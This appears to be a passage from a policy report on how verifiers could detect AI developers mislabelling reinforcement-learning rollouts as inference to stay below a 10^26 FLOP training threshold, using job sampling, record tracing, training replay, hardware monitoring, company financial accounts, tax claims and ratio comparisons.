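The number of checks a verifier needs depends on the share of labels that are false and hardly at all on the size of the company. Selecting jobs with equal probability wastes effort on small ones. Suppose the example developer has 100,000 jobs labelled "inference", which took 300 million chip-hours in total. Of these, 1,400 generated its 14 million chip-hours of rollouts. If every job is equally likely to be selected, the verifier needs 213 checks for a 95% chance of selecting at least one rollout job. If a job's chance of selection is proportional to its chip-hours, the verifier needs 63.

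If a verifier checks 59 jobs, sampled in proportion to their chip-hours, and finds no wrong labels, up to 5% of the inference time could still be mislabelled. That is 15 million chip-hours, more than all the rollouts used. Moving about 7 million chip-hours to inference would bring the model below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier should check enough jobs to detect a mislabelled share of 2.3%, which takes 127 checks.

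Selecting a rollout job is useful only if the verifier can then identify it as one. Re-running the job won't show this, because the declared model did generate the rollouts. A verifier who re-ran all 1,400 jobs would find that every output matched.

### Tracing one batch of rollouts

To find out what the text was for, the verifier has to follow it after generation. The table traces one batch of the size used for INTELLECT-3, with 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts. It assumes that for 40 of the prompts, all 16 rollouts got the same score. A manifest lists a dataset's contents and their sources.

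| Step | What happens | Record that the step can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Servers write 4,096 rollouts | Request log with the text and the version of the weights |
| 2 | The system stores them | Storage log with the accounts that wrote and read the file |
| 3 | A grader scores them | Score file with an identifier for each rollout |
| 4 | A filter discards 640 rollouts | Manifest of the 3,456 that remain |
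| 5 | The learner trains on the 3,456 | Learner log with the batch and step numbers |
| 6 | The servers load the new weights | Reload message with the new version number |

Re-running the inference job tests only step 1, whereas steps 2 to 5 connect the text to a change in the weights.

A verifier can trace outputs forwards by sampling a request from the jobs labelled "inference" and searching for its output in score files, manifests and learner logs. The verifier can also work backwards, sampling examples from the learner's data and asking where each came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a check of this second kind, in which a company shows that a text came from a public dataset, a third party or a program that generated it.

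Backward tracing is probably the better place to start. In reinforcement learning, nearly all the learner's training data comes from rollouts, so tracing a small sample should identify the jobs that generated it, whatever their labels. The verifier then has to count all the tokens those jobs generated, including those the learner discarded.

Some systems may send rollouts straight from one machine to another without saving a file, and a learner may store tokens as numbers, which the verifier has to convert before searching for a match. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that nobody trained on the text. If the verifier does match a long output, that is strong evidence that somebody trained on it, although the company may have decided to reuse the text only after labelling the job.

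The company also writes most of these records itself, along with the files that link checkpoints. The hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose would give the verifier one independent source. Answers to outside customers should appear in the outgoing traffic, so the company would have to explain a supposed customer job whose text never left the data centre. The devices sit only on a data centre's outside connections, so they would not record rollouts that stayed inside it.

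### Replaying parts of a training run

A verifier can also start with the training run and check how much computation it took. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that developers keep a training transcript with everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, settings, random seeds and regular checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the resulting weights with those saved at the later checkpoint.

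Run A in the earlier log audit used 8,192 chips for 40 days. With hourly checkpoints, it has 960 segments. Replaying 59 of them takes about 483,000 chip-hours, or 6% of the original run's compute. A 1,000-chip cluster would need 20 days to do this.

A transcript can expose a false label because it has to cover the whole run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a check that training began from verifiably random weights. In the log audit, run B started from run A's checkpoint, so a transcript of B alone would fail this check. The company would have to add A's transcript, even though it had labelled A as research.

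Reinforcement learning is harder to verify this way than ordinary pre-training, where a verifier can require a random data order that makes a false transcript difficult to construct. Rollouts do not exist until the model generates them, so nobody can fix their order in advance, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers only a tentative solution. But the verifier cannot replay a learner update without the rollouts used in it, so a complete transcript would include them and give the verifier a minimum figure for the amount of generation.

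Later work tries to make replay more private and reduce the computation it needs. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider records the values passed between blocks of a model's layers, and their hashes, during fine-tuning and inference. A client can then check a single block by recalculating it inside a secure area of a processor, allowing for small numerical differences.

### Monitoring changes in the weights

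Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which an inspector could compare with the transcripts. The inspector would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 8,192 of 100,000 chips were training a model, 36 randomly chosen chips would include at least one of those with 95% probability.

The same snapshots could help distinguish generating rollouts from serving customers. Chips that generate rollouts receive new weights after nearly every update, about every 25 minutes for INTELLECT-3, while a chatbot's servers might receive them a few times a year. If the weights on a group of chips booked as inference matched successive versions from a learner, the verifier would have good reason to trace those chips' output.

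Weights can also change often for innocent reasons, such as when a job evaluates a series of checkpoints. And this check would miss synthetic data generated by a model whose weights stay fixed.

Server logs may already record when new weights arrive, but the company could edit those logs. Snapshots that it could not alter would need secure hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing a small monitoring processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip to produce compute receipts. That processor could also save the snapshots.

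### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips set aside for inference. Chips training one model constantly exchange weight changes, whereas inference needs to send only text in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups.

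The proposal calculates a limit on each group's traffic using Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. Inference would need at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Some techniques might reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second. The proposal sets the limit at 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even training that uses these techniques about 100 times slower.

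Loading the Llama model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the proposal allows a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. The limit might also prevent groups from generating images and video. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing the company's code. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building a similar control into the hardware, with encrypted links that verify or restrict how many chips work together.

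*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these limits would not stop chips from generating training data. Rollouts are a partial exception, because the slow link can carry their text but is too slow for the new weights. The example developer's 1-terabyte weight file would take 93 days to arrive, or 22 hours if the company could compress it a hundredfold. With a fast connection every two days, the weights could be about 115 updates old at INTELLECT-3's pace. INTELLECT-3's limit was eight versions, so its training system could not have run normally over such links.

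### Methods that are ready and methods that are not

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of several of these methods. "High" means no major technical obstacle is known, and "medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times it gives cover both design and introduction.

| Method | Position in late 2026 | Feasibility rating |
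|---|---|---|
| Tracing outputs through company records | Usable if the company kept them and grants access | Not rated |
| Keeping training transcripts | Usable with existing software | High, under 1 year |
| Re-running jobs or training segments in a cluster both sides trust | Comparison software exists, but the trusted cluster is a proposal | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring beside each chip | Proposal | Medium, 2–5 years |
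| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposal based on existing equipment | High, under 1 or 2 years |

The report gives both times for slow links, in different places. Its estimates date from November 2024, and the researchers have low confidence in most of them. The estimates assume a political effort comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the periods would begin only once governments made that effort.

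The ratings are also about rival states that suspect each other of tampering with chips. A regulator checking a company in its own jurisdiction could accept less protection and have staff supervise the re-runs on the company's premises. Karvonen and colleagues have released their comparison method as an add-on to vLLM, the serving software used for INTELLECT-3's rollouts. A company could start recording seeds and weight versions now, which would also help it find faults in its service to customers, since the same comparison can reveal them.

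## How AI companies report compute costs to investors and tax authorities

AI companies report compute to investors and tax authorities in dollars instead of FLOP, and under different rules. The labels that benefit a company in these reports are often not the ones that would lower its training total. A verifier can therefore compare how the company labeled the same work for different readers.

### Where compute appears in an income statement

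An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts expenses to arrive at a profit or loss. Software companies usually sort their expenses by purpose, so an AI company's compute can appear on several lines:

- **Cost of revenue** is the cost of providing the product, including the chips that answer paying customers.
- **Research and development** covers building new models, including pre-training, experiments and rollouts.
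- **Sales and marketing** is the cost of winning customers, and some companies include the cost of free use here.
- **General and administrative** covers running the company and normally includes little compute.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the cost of revenue. Investors use it to judge how profitable a product could become as sales grow. If a company moves an expense from cost of revenue to research and development, its gross margin rises but its operating profit stays the same.

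The cost of serving free users is difficult to classify. When a chatbot answers someone who doesn't pay, the company is providing its product, advertising its subscriptions and perhaps collecting training data. An accountant could make a case for booking the compute as cost of revenue, sales and marketing, or research and development.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI sorts its expenses by purpose. The figures below come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* by Zitron, who obtained audited financial documents and says the Financial Times independently verified them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

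| Line, 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.047 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $527 million | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $42 million | 3% |
| All expenses | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider for years, so these payments give a rough idea of how OpenAI booked its compute. Zitron thinks the research payments most likely paid for training models. They probably also paid for experiments and other development work.

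The payments are an imperfect measure of compute. News organisations have reported that OpenAI gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would be $2.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI books that share as a cost of revenue, less than $3.5 billion of the $6.047 billion would be for computing. OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, and those charges are somewhere in the remaining amounts. The $527 million in sales and marketing could have paid for free users' requests, but also for software or joint advertising.

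OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% in 2024, on revenue of $3.7 billion and cost of revenue of $2.65 billion, to about 43% on revenue of $13.07 billion. Lower serving costs or higher prices could explain the increase. The company could also have moved some costs of free use into sales and marketing, which grew fivefold while revenue grew three and a half times. Ordinary advertising and hiring could equally explain that growth, and the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

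### Anthropic's single compute line

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for a share sale, on 26 October 2026. The income statement reports compute on one line, "compute and infrastructure", which rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

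The line appears to cover both building models and serving them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes it as the data centre capacity that runs Anthropic's models, which could mean serving alone. But *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research company Sacra, notes that the line includes spending on more than customer requests, so subtracting it from revenue does not give gross profit.

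Anthropic also divides revenue by the compute line and calls the result "compute efficiency". It wants to keep improving this ratio, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The table uses figures from EconoTimes and Sacra, and derives compute for each of the first two quarters of 2026 from the half-year total and the second-quarter ratio.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
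|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $1.72 |

The third-quarter figures come from the first amendment to the prospectus, dated 2 November, which mainly updated the accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. Compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

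The ratio also depends on Anthropic's prices. Sacra reports that the company estimates price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no price cuts, the third-quarter ratio would have been about 1.78. A change in the ratio is therefore poor evidence that the amount of computation changed.

Anthropic combines research and serving compute in a single line, so it cannot improve the ratio by calling serving "research". But outsiders cannot use that line to check how the company divided its compute between the two, whereas OpenAI's accounts at least show a division they can question.

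### Choices the accounting rules allow

US rules permit both presentations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' reports, lists the main lines an income statement should have, but in practice companies have considerable flexibility. Airlines, for example, commonly list wages and fuel instead of a cost of revenue.

A company that sorts compute costs by purpose has to decide which work is research and development. The US accounting standard defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or significantly better product, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design. It excludes routine improvements to existing products and routine testing during commercial production.

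Pre-training a new model fits this definition easily. A monthly fine-tuning run that corrects small faults in a chatbot may be a routine improvement, which a company could reasonably book outside research and development. The run still updates the model's parameters, so it counts towards the training total under the EU guidelines. The company would then classify the same run differently in its accounts and its compute report, while following the rules for each.

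Under software accounting rules, a company may also, in some circumstances, record development costs as an asset and expense them over later years. If it did this with a training run, the cost could appear in cost of revenue long after the run ended.

A company has to disclose its total research and development expense even if its income statement has no such line, so a verifier can look for the figure in the notes to the accounts. The company must also explain a change in how it presents an item from one period to the next. If compute moved from research to cost of revenue shortly before a model reached a threshold, a verifier could start with that explanation.

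### Incentives from investors, tax rules and compute thresholds

Booking serving costs as research benefits a company seeking investment because it raises the company's reported gross margin. If OpenAI had moved $1 billion of its 2025 cost of revenue to research and development, its gross margin would have been about 50% instead of 43%, and its operating loss would still have been $20.92 billion. Nothing in the published figures suggests that it did so.

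Compute labeled as research can qualify for the US research tax credit. The credit covers spending on experiments to develop a new or improved product, including the cost of renting chips for that work, but not depreciation (the yearly share of the purchase price) on chips the company owns. Compute used to answer ordinary customer requests does not qualify.

Under the simplified method, the credit is

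14% × (this year's qualifying spending − half the average of the previous three years).

At $2 per chip-hour, the example developer's 14 million chip-hours of rollouts cost $28 million. If all of that qualified, it would add $3.9 million to the year's credit. It would also raise the average used to calculate the next three years' credits, reducing each by about $0.65 million and leaving a gain of roughly $2 million before other tax adjustments. A company with large losses may have to wait years to use the credit, so its incentive is weaker.

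For tax years beginning from 2022 to 2024, US companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years but could deduct ordinary operating costs at once, which gave them a reason to avoid the research label. A verifier can therefore expect that some companies defined research narrowly in their tax returns for those years. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

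A compute threshold instead rewards the label "inference". The next table compares the incentives for the example developer's rollouts.

| Reader | Label that helps the company | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Research and development | Higher gross margin |
| Tax authority | Research | Up to $3.9 million more credit in the first year |
| Compute regulator | Inference | Reported total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

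A company could avoid any contradiction by calling the rollouts a cost of serving customers in all its reporting, but this would lower its gross margin and forfeit the credit. If the example developer has revenue of $1.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $572 million, adding the rollouts would cut its gross margin from 52% to 50%. A company that badly wanted to stay below a threshold might accept these losses.

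### Comparing the labels given to different readers

Suppose the example developer instead labels its compute in whatever way suits it for each reader of its accounts. It used 786 million of its 876 million chip-hours that year and left the rest idle.

| Work | Chip-hours | Accounts for investors | Compute report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and learner updates | 62 million | Research and development | Training |
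| Rollouts | 14 million | Research and development | Inference |
| Other development work | 424 million | Research and development | Research |
| Serving customers | 286 million | Cost of revenue | Inference |

The accounts attribute 500 million chip-hours to research and development and 286 million to serving, while the compute report lists 486 million for training and research and 300 million for serving. Both pairs of figures differ by 14 million, in opposite directions, which suggests that the two documents categorize one group of jobs differently.

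A verifier could look for this pattern as follows:

1. Ask for the chip-hours behind each line of the accounts and behind the research tax claim.
2. Check that all the figures cover the same machines and the same months.
3. Compare them with the categories in the compute report.
4. Ask the company to list the jobs that account for each difference.
5. Apply the reporting rule to those jobs.

The published accounts are too coarse to show whether compute has been mislabeled. Rollouts costing $28 million would be about 0.15% of OpenAI's research and development line for 2025, which also includes salaries. A financial audit might not catch a wrong label of that size either, because auditors concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors and this one would leave profit unchanged. The verifier needs the job-level records that link the ledger to the cluster.

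The tax claim may be the most useful of these documents, because a company has to connect the spending with a particular product and show that it was experimenting. Form 6765, the federal form for the credit, has a separate line for computer rental costs. If the example developer claimed its rollouts as part of developing a named model, it would struggle to convince a regulator that they were unrelated to that model's development. But US tax returns are confidential by law, so an AI regulator would usually have to get the claim from the company.

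Work that a company claims as "research" for tax purposes may not belong in a training total, since the company could also claim experiments whose weights it discarded.

### How honest definitions produce the same gap

The pattern in the example can arise without deception, because rollouts are classified by purpose in the accounts and by what the chips did in an engineering log. An honest company could clear this up by showing where it added the rollouts back to its training total.

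Other differences arise because each document covers different things. A tax claim omits chips the company owns and research it carries out abroad. Accounts may put free use under marketing, a category a compute log is unlikely to have, and may spread the cost of idle chips across cost centres.

Price differences can create an even larger gap. Suppose the example developer does its research on short-term rentals at $3 per chip-hour and serves customers from long contracts at $1.50. Its 500 million research chip-hours then cost $1.5 billion, and its 286 million serving chip-hours cost $429 million. An investigator who converted both amounts at the average price of about $2.45 would calculate 611 million chip-hours of research and 175 million of serving. Even with every cost labeled correctly, this would overstate research and understate serving by 111 million chip-hours, about eight times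 the size of the rollouts.

Anthropic's accounts show that about half of its third-quarter compute spending went on the more expensive short-term contracts, so a difference in dollars between two kinds of work may not reflect a difference in computation. A verifier should first ask which contracts the company assigned to which work.

### More detailed expense reports from 2027

A US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to break down the expenses on their income statements. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in November 2024. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports in years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will first apply it in its annual report for 2027, normally published in early 2028.

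Companies will have to show, in a note to the accounts, how much of each relevant expense line consists of certain types of cost, including employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets (the gradual write-off of assets such as software and patents) and purchases of inventory. They must describe the rest of each line in words. They must also disclose their total selling expenses and, once a year, their definition of selling expenses. That definition could show whether a company treats free use of its products as a selling cost.

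For a company that reports as OpenAI does, the breakdown would help limit estimates of research compute spending. If its $19.18 billion of research and development included $7 billion of employee pay, at most $12.18 billion could have gone to compute, and probably less, because the remainder would include other costs. Depreciation within the same line would show roughly how much the company spent on its own equipment for research, though not which jobs used it.

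Rented compute has no category of its own, so a cloud bill would normally fall into the remainder. Anthropic's depreciation figure would probably show little about its chips at first. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, while its compute expense was $8.945 billion. The depreciation figure could become more informative if Anthropic buys more chips for its planned data centres.

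The rule also does not require companies to separate training from serving. If Anthropic keeps its single compute line, the note will divide that line by type of cost, and each amount will still combine training and serving. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gives a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, so the company may be among the first large AI developers to publish such a note.

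An existing rule requires public companies to disclose, for each business segment, the significant expenses they regularly report to the executive who allocates resources, usually the chief executive. The rule applies even to a company with a single segment. If that executive regularly received separate figures for training and serving costs, the company might have to publish them. The company could still define "training" in its own way, so a verifier would need the definition before comparing the figure with a reported FLOP total.

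## Comparing reported training compute with total spending and capacity

Before checking individual transactions, financial auditors often use analytical review, in which they predict a figure from other figures and ask about any large difference. A verifier can do the same for compute with little more than a company's chip count, bills and reported totals. However, the example developer has to move only 10²⁵ FLOP to bring its model down to the 10²⁶ threshold. That is 0.8% of what its fleet performs in a year, and predictions of compute are seldom that exact.

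### How auditors form and test an expectation

Auditors of listed US companies follow PCAOB's *AS 2305*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The international equivalent is ISA 520. Its British and Irish text, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), comes from the Financial Reporting Council and asks the auditor to:

1. decide whether other data can predict the figure;
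2. judge how reliable those data are;
3. calculate the expected figure, and check that it is precise enough to reveal an error that matters;
4. set the largest difference to accept without investigation;
5. investigate anything larger by asking managers and checking their answers against other evidence.

The FRC gives rent as a good example of income that an auditor can predict, because the number of apartments, the rent for each and the vacancy rate predict a building's income so well that the auditor may not need to check individual payments. Research spending is harder to predict because it depends on managers' choices. A company's total chip-hours can be predicted like rent, since the total depends on the number of chips and the hours in a year, but managers decide how many of those chip-hours go to training.

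The acceptable difference shrinks as the risk of a wrong figure grows. For a compute threshold, it should be smaller than the distance between the model's expected total and the threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for the example developer.

The prediction must also use data that are independent of the figure being tested. In June 2024, the PCAOB proposed to ban what it calls circular auditing, in which auditors build their expectation from the company's own amount (PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*). A verifier would make this mistake by adding up the compute of jobs labelled "training" and comparing the sum with the reported training total. The two would agree no matter how many labels were false. Chip inventories, cloud invoices and electricity bills are better starting points.

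Even a well-built expectation has limited value against deliberate falsification. The PCAOB warns that analytical procedures alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud", because managers who can override controls may also have adjusted the figures that the auditor compares. A verifier should therefore use the method to decide which records to request, and should not clear a company just because the result looks normal.

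### Predicting a fleet's total compute

For the example developer, the chip count gives 876 million chip-hours, or 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A verifier could also estimate chip-hours from the company's bill, which would be about $1.75 billion for the year at $2 per chip-hour. A verifier who knew the price could recover the 876 million chip-hours exactly. If the verifier knew only that prices ranged from $1.50 to $3.00, the estimate could be anywhere from 584 million to 1.17 billion chip-hours.

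Epoch AI has used both routes for OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which Nvidia chips OpenAI had probably added each year and how much power each needed, and estimated that the total was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. It also used OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion to estimate the spending rate at the end of the year, then divided that rate by the price of a chip-hour to get 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 by power and 506,000 by spending.

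Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
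| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between these laboratories and other work, such as recommending content. Even OpenAI's interval spans 934,000 chips. In a year at 40% utilisation, that many H100s could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for more than a hundred training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. These estimates can show whether a declared fleet is plausible, but a verifier testing a training total needs an exact count from the company, its cloud providers or an inspection.

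### The share of R&D spending that goes to final runs

Once the verifier knows the fleet's total, it needs to estimate how much of it a company would normally spend on the models it releases. The best public evidence comes from Denain and Wu, who estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
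|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released in a period starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a training run some months before it releases the model. They converted each model's training FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. Because they did not know the companies' utilisation or prices, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

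The results are uncertain, and MiniMax's depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, whose compute could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes MiniMax's spending on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees to outside compute suppliers and omits the company's own hardware. The article's assumed utilisation rates for reinforcement learning are also inconsistent, at 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, and a lower rate makes the same run more expensive.

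Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 spending at $2 billion for research and $5 billion for R&D in total. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

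The cost of the final runs is no more certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million, or 2.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, with all three at their low ends, and $1.19 billion, or 24%, with all three at their high ends. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that the 9.6% figure is a rough estimate.

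### The ratio test on the example developer

Assume for simplicity that the example developer's fleet is never idle and that 60% of its computation, 7.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, goes to R&D. The model's 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP are then 14.5% of R&D. If the company books the rollouts as inference, both the training total and the R&D total fall by 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

(1.1 × 10²⁶ − 2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (7.56 × 10²⁶ − 2 × 10²⁵) ≈ 12.2%.

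Both shares are within the range of 9.6 to 22.6%, so the ratio alone would not be enough to detect the move. If the company booked the rollouts as research, the R&D total would stay the same, which would make the share 11.9%, also within the range.

The table shows how much compute the company could book as inference before its share fell below different limits.

| Limit below which the verifier investigates | Compute moved before reaching the limit | Part of the model's compute |
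|---|---|---|
| 6.4%, the low end for MiniMax without Hailuo | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 60% |
| 9.6%, the lowest of the three estimates | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38% |
| 13.5%, one point below the company's true share | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8% |

A verifier using the peer estimates would notice a shift only if it were about twice the size of the rollouts. A company that starts near the top of the range could hide even more. If its true share were 22.6%, its model would have taken 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company could leave out almost two thirds of that before its share fell below 9.6%. The verifier would have to predict the share to within about one percentage point to catch the smallest shift that matters for the example developer.

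The verifier also has to compare figures in the same unit, because Denain and Wu's figures are shares of spending, while a threshold is set in FLOP. They note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since researchers wait between runs, debug and restart failed jobs. If the other R&D work had half the utilisation of the final runs, final runs that took 9.6 to 22.6% of the spending would have performed 17.5 to 36.9% of the FLOP. The example developer's honestly reported 14.5% would look suspiciously low against that range.

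Rollouts have the opposite effect, because at 10% utilisation they take 56 million chip-hours instead of 14 million. If total R&D stayed at 526 million chip-hours, the model's share of R&D time would be 22.4% before the move and 13.2% after it. The fall is 9 points instead of 2, so this move would be much easier to see in money or chip-hours than in FLOP. But both shares are still within the observed range, so a verifier without an earlier figure for the same company would have no reason to question the lower one.

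### Comparing a company with its peers and its past

Reclassifying rollouts as inference also changes how the company appears to divide its chips between R&D and serving customers. The next table shows this division for four developers. The figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI, and the shares are calculated from the dollar amounts.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
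|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. They are based on press reports of Anthropic's "optimistic" projections, and Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%.

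Moving the rollouts would lower the example developer's R&D share from 60% to 58.4%, a much smaller change than the differences between these companies. Comparing more similar companies would help, but it is not obvious which ones are similar. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

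A company's own history is usually a better guide than its peers if the company is fairly stable, but AI developers' computing fleets are changing too much for last year's ratio to be a good guide to this year's. OpenAI's R&D share fell by roughly 24 points in one year, with no sign of relabelling. Its computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

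Counting by calendar year can also distort the training share. If the example developer had done 30 million of its 52 million chip-hours of pre-training in the previous November and December, its training share for the year would be 8.7%, below all three of Denain and Wu's estimates, even though every label was correct. A verifier can avoid this by adding up each model's compute from start to finish.

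Shorter periods and narrower ratios make a trend more useful. The PCAOB advises auditors that monthly amounts generally work better than annual ones. The example developer uses about 350 million chip-hours a year for inference, or 29 million a month. Counting its 14 million chip-hours of rollouts as inference would add 4% to the annual figure. If the company generated them all in one month, they would add 48% to that month's figure. Spread over six months, they would add 8% to each.

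A ratio between two closely linked activities is even more sensitive. The example developer's rollouts used 1.33 times as much FLOP as its learner updates. If the company reported a similar ratio for its previous model and no rollouts for the new one, the verifier could see without a statistical test that something had changed. The company might have switched to another training method, such as distillation, and its settings files would show that.

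The verifier can also compare a company's records from before and after a threshold takes effect. New York's law, for example, applies from 1 January 2027. If a company's recorded inference jumped that month while its customers' use stayed flat, the verifier should ask which jobs had changed category. Inconsistent treatment of the company's own models would be more telling. The company has no reason to reclassify rollouts for a small model far below the threshold, so if it counted those as training but counted rollouts for a model near 10²⁶ as inference, an unclear rule would be a poor explanation.

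A regulator with reports from many companies could also look for an unusual number of totals just under the threshold. These could result from underreporting, but a company may also lawfully train a slightly smaller model to avoid the extra duties. The regulator would have to examine individual models to determine which explanation applies.

### Checking claimed inference against tokens served

Compute that leaves the training total for inference has to appear as extra inference, and the verifier can test that figure against what customers received. At about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters,

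expected inference = 2N × tokens served.

For the example developer's 500-billion-parameter model, 2N is 10¹² FLOP per token. The company used 5.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP for customers, or 504 trillion tokens. If it added the rollouts to this figure, it would claim 5.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 524 trillion tokens. If its customer records show only 504 trillion, the other 20 trillion are the rollouts.

Customer records are fairly independent evidence where the company charges by the token, because its customers hold matching invoices. Free users have no invoices, and staff who use the company's own coding agents may not appear in customer records either. A company could truthfully attribute a gap of 20 trillion tokens to internal use. The verifier would then ask for those internal users' request logs, which are a much smaller set to search than the logs for all inference.

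A gap of 4% would be hard to see because the formula is only approximate. Companies reuse stored results when a model reads the same text again. If reused text made up a quarter of the 504 trillion tokens, the formula would overstate the compute for customers by about a third, far more than 4%. Long conversations make the formula understate compute, because the model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A company with several models needs a separate calculation for each, since a small model may use a hundredth of the FLOP per token of a large one.

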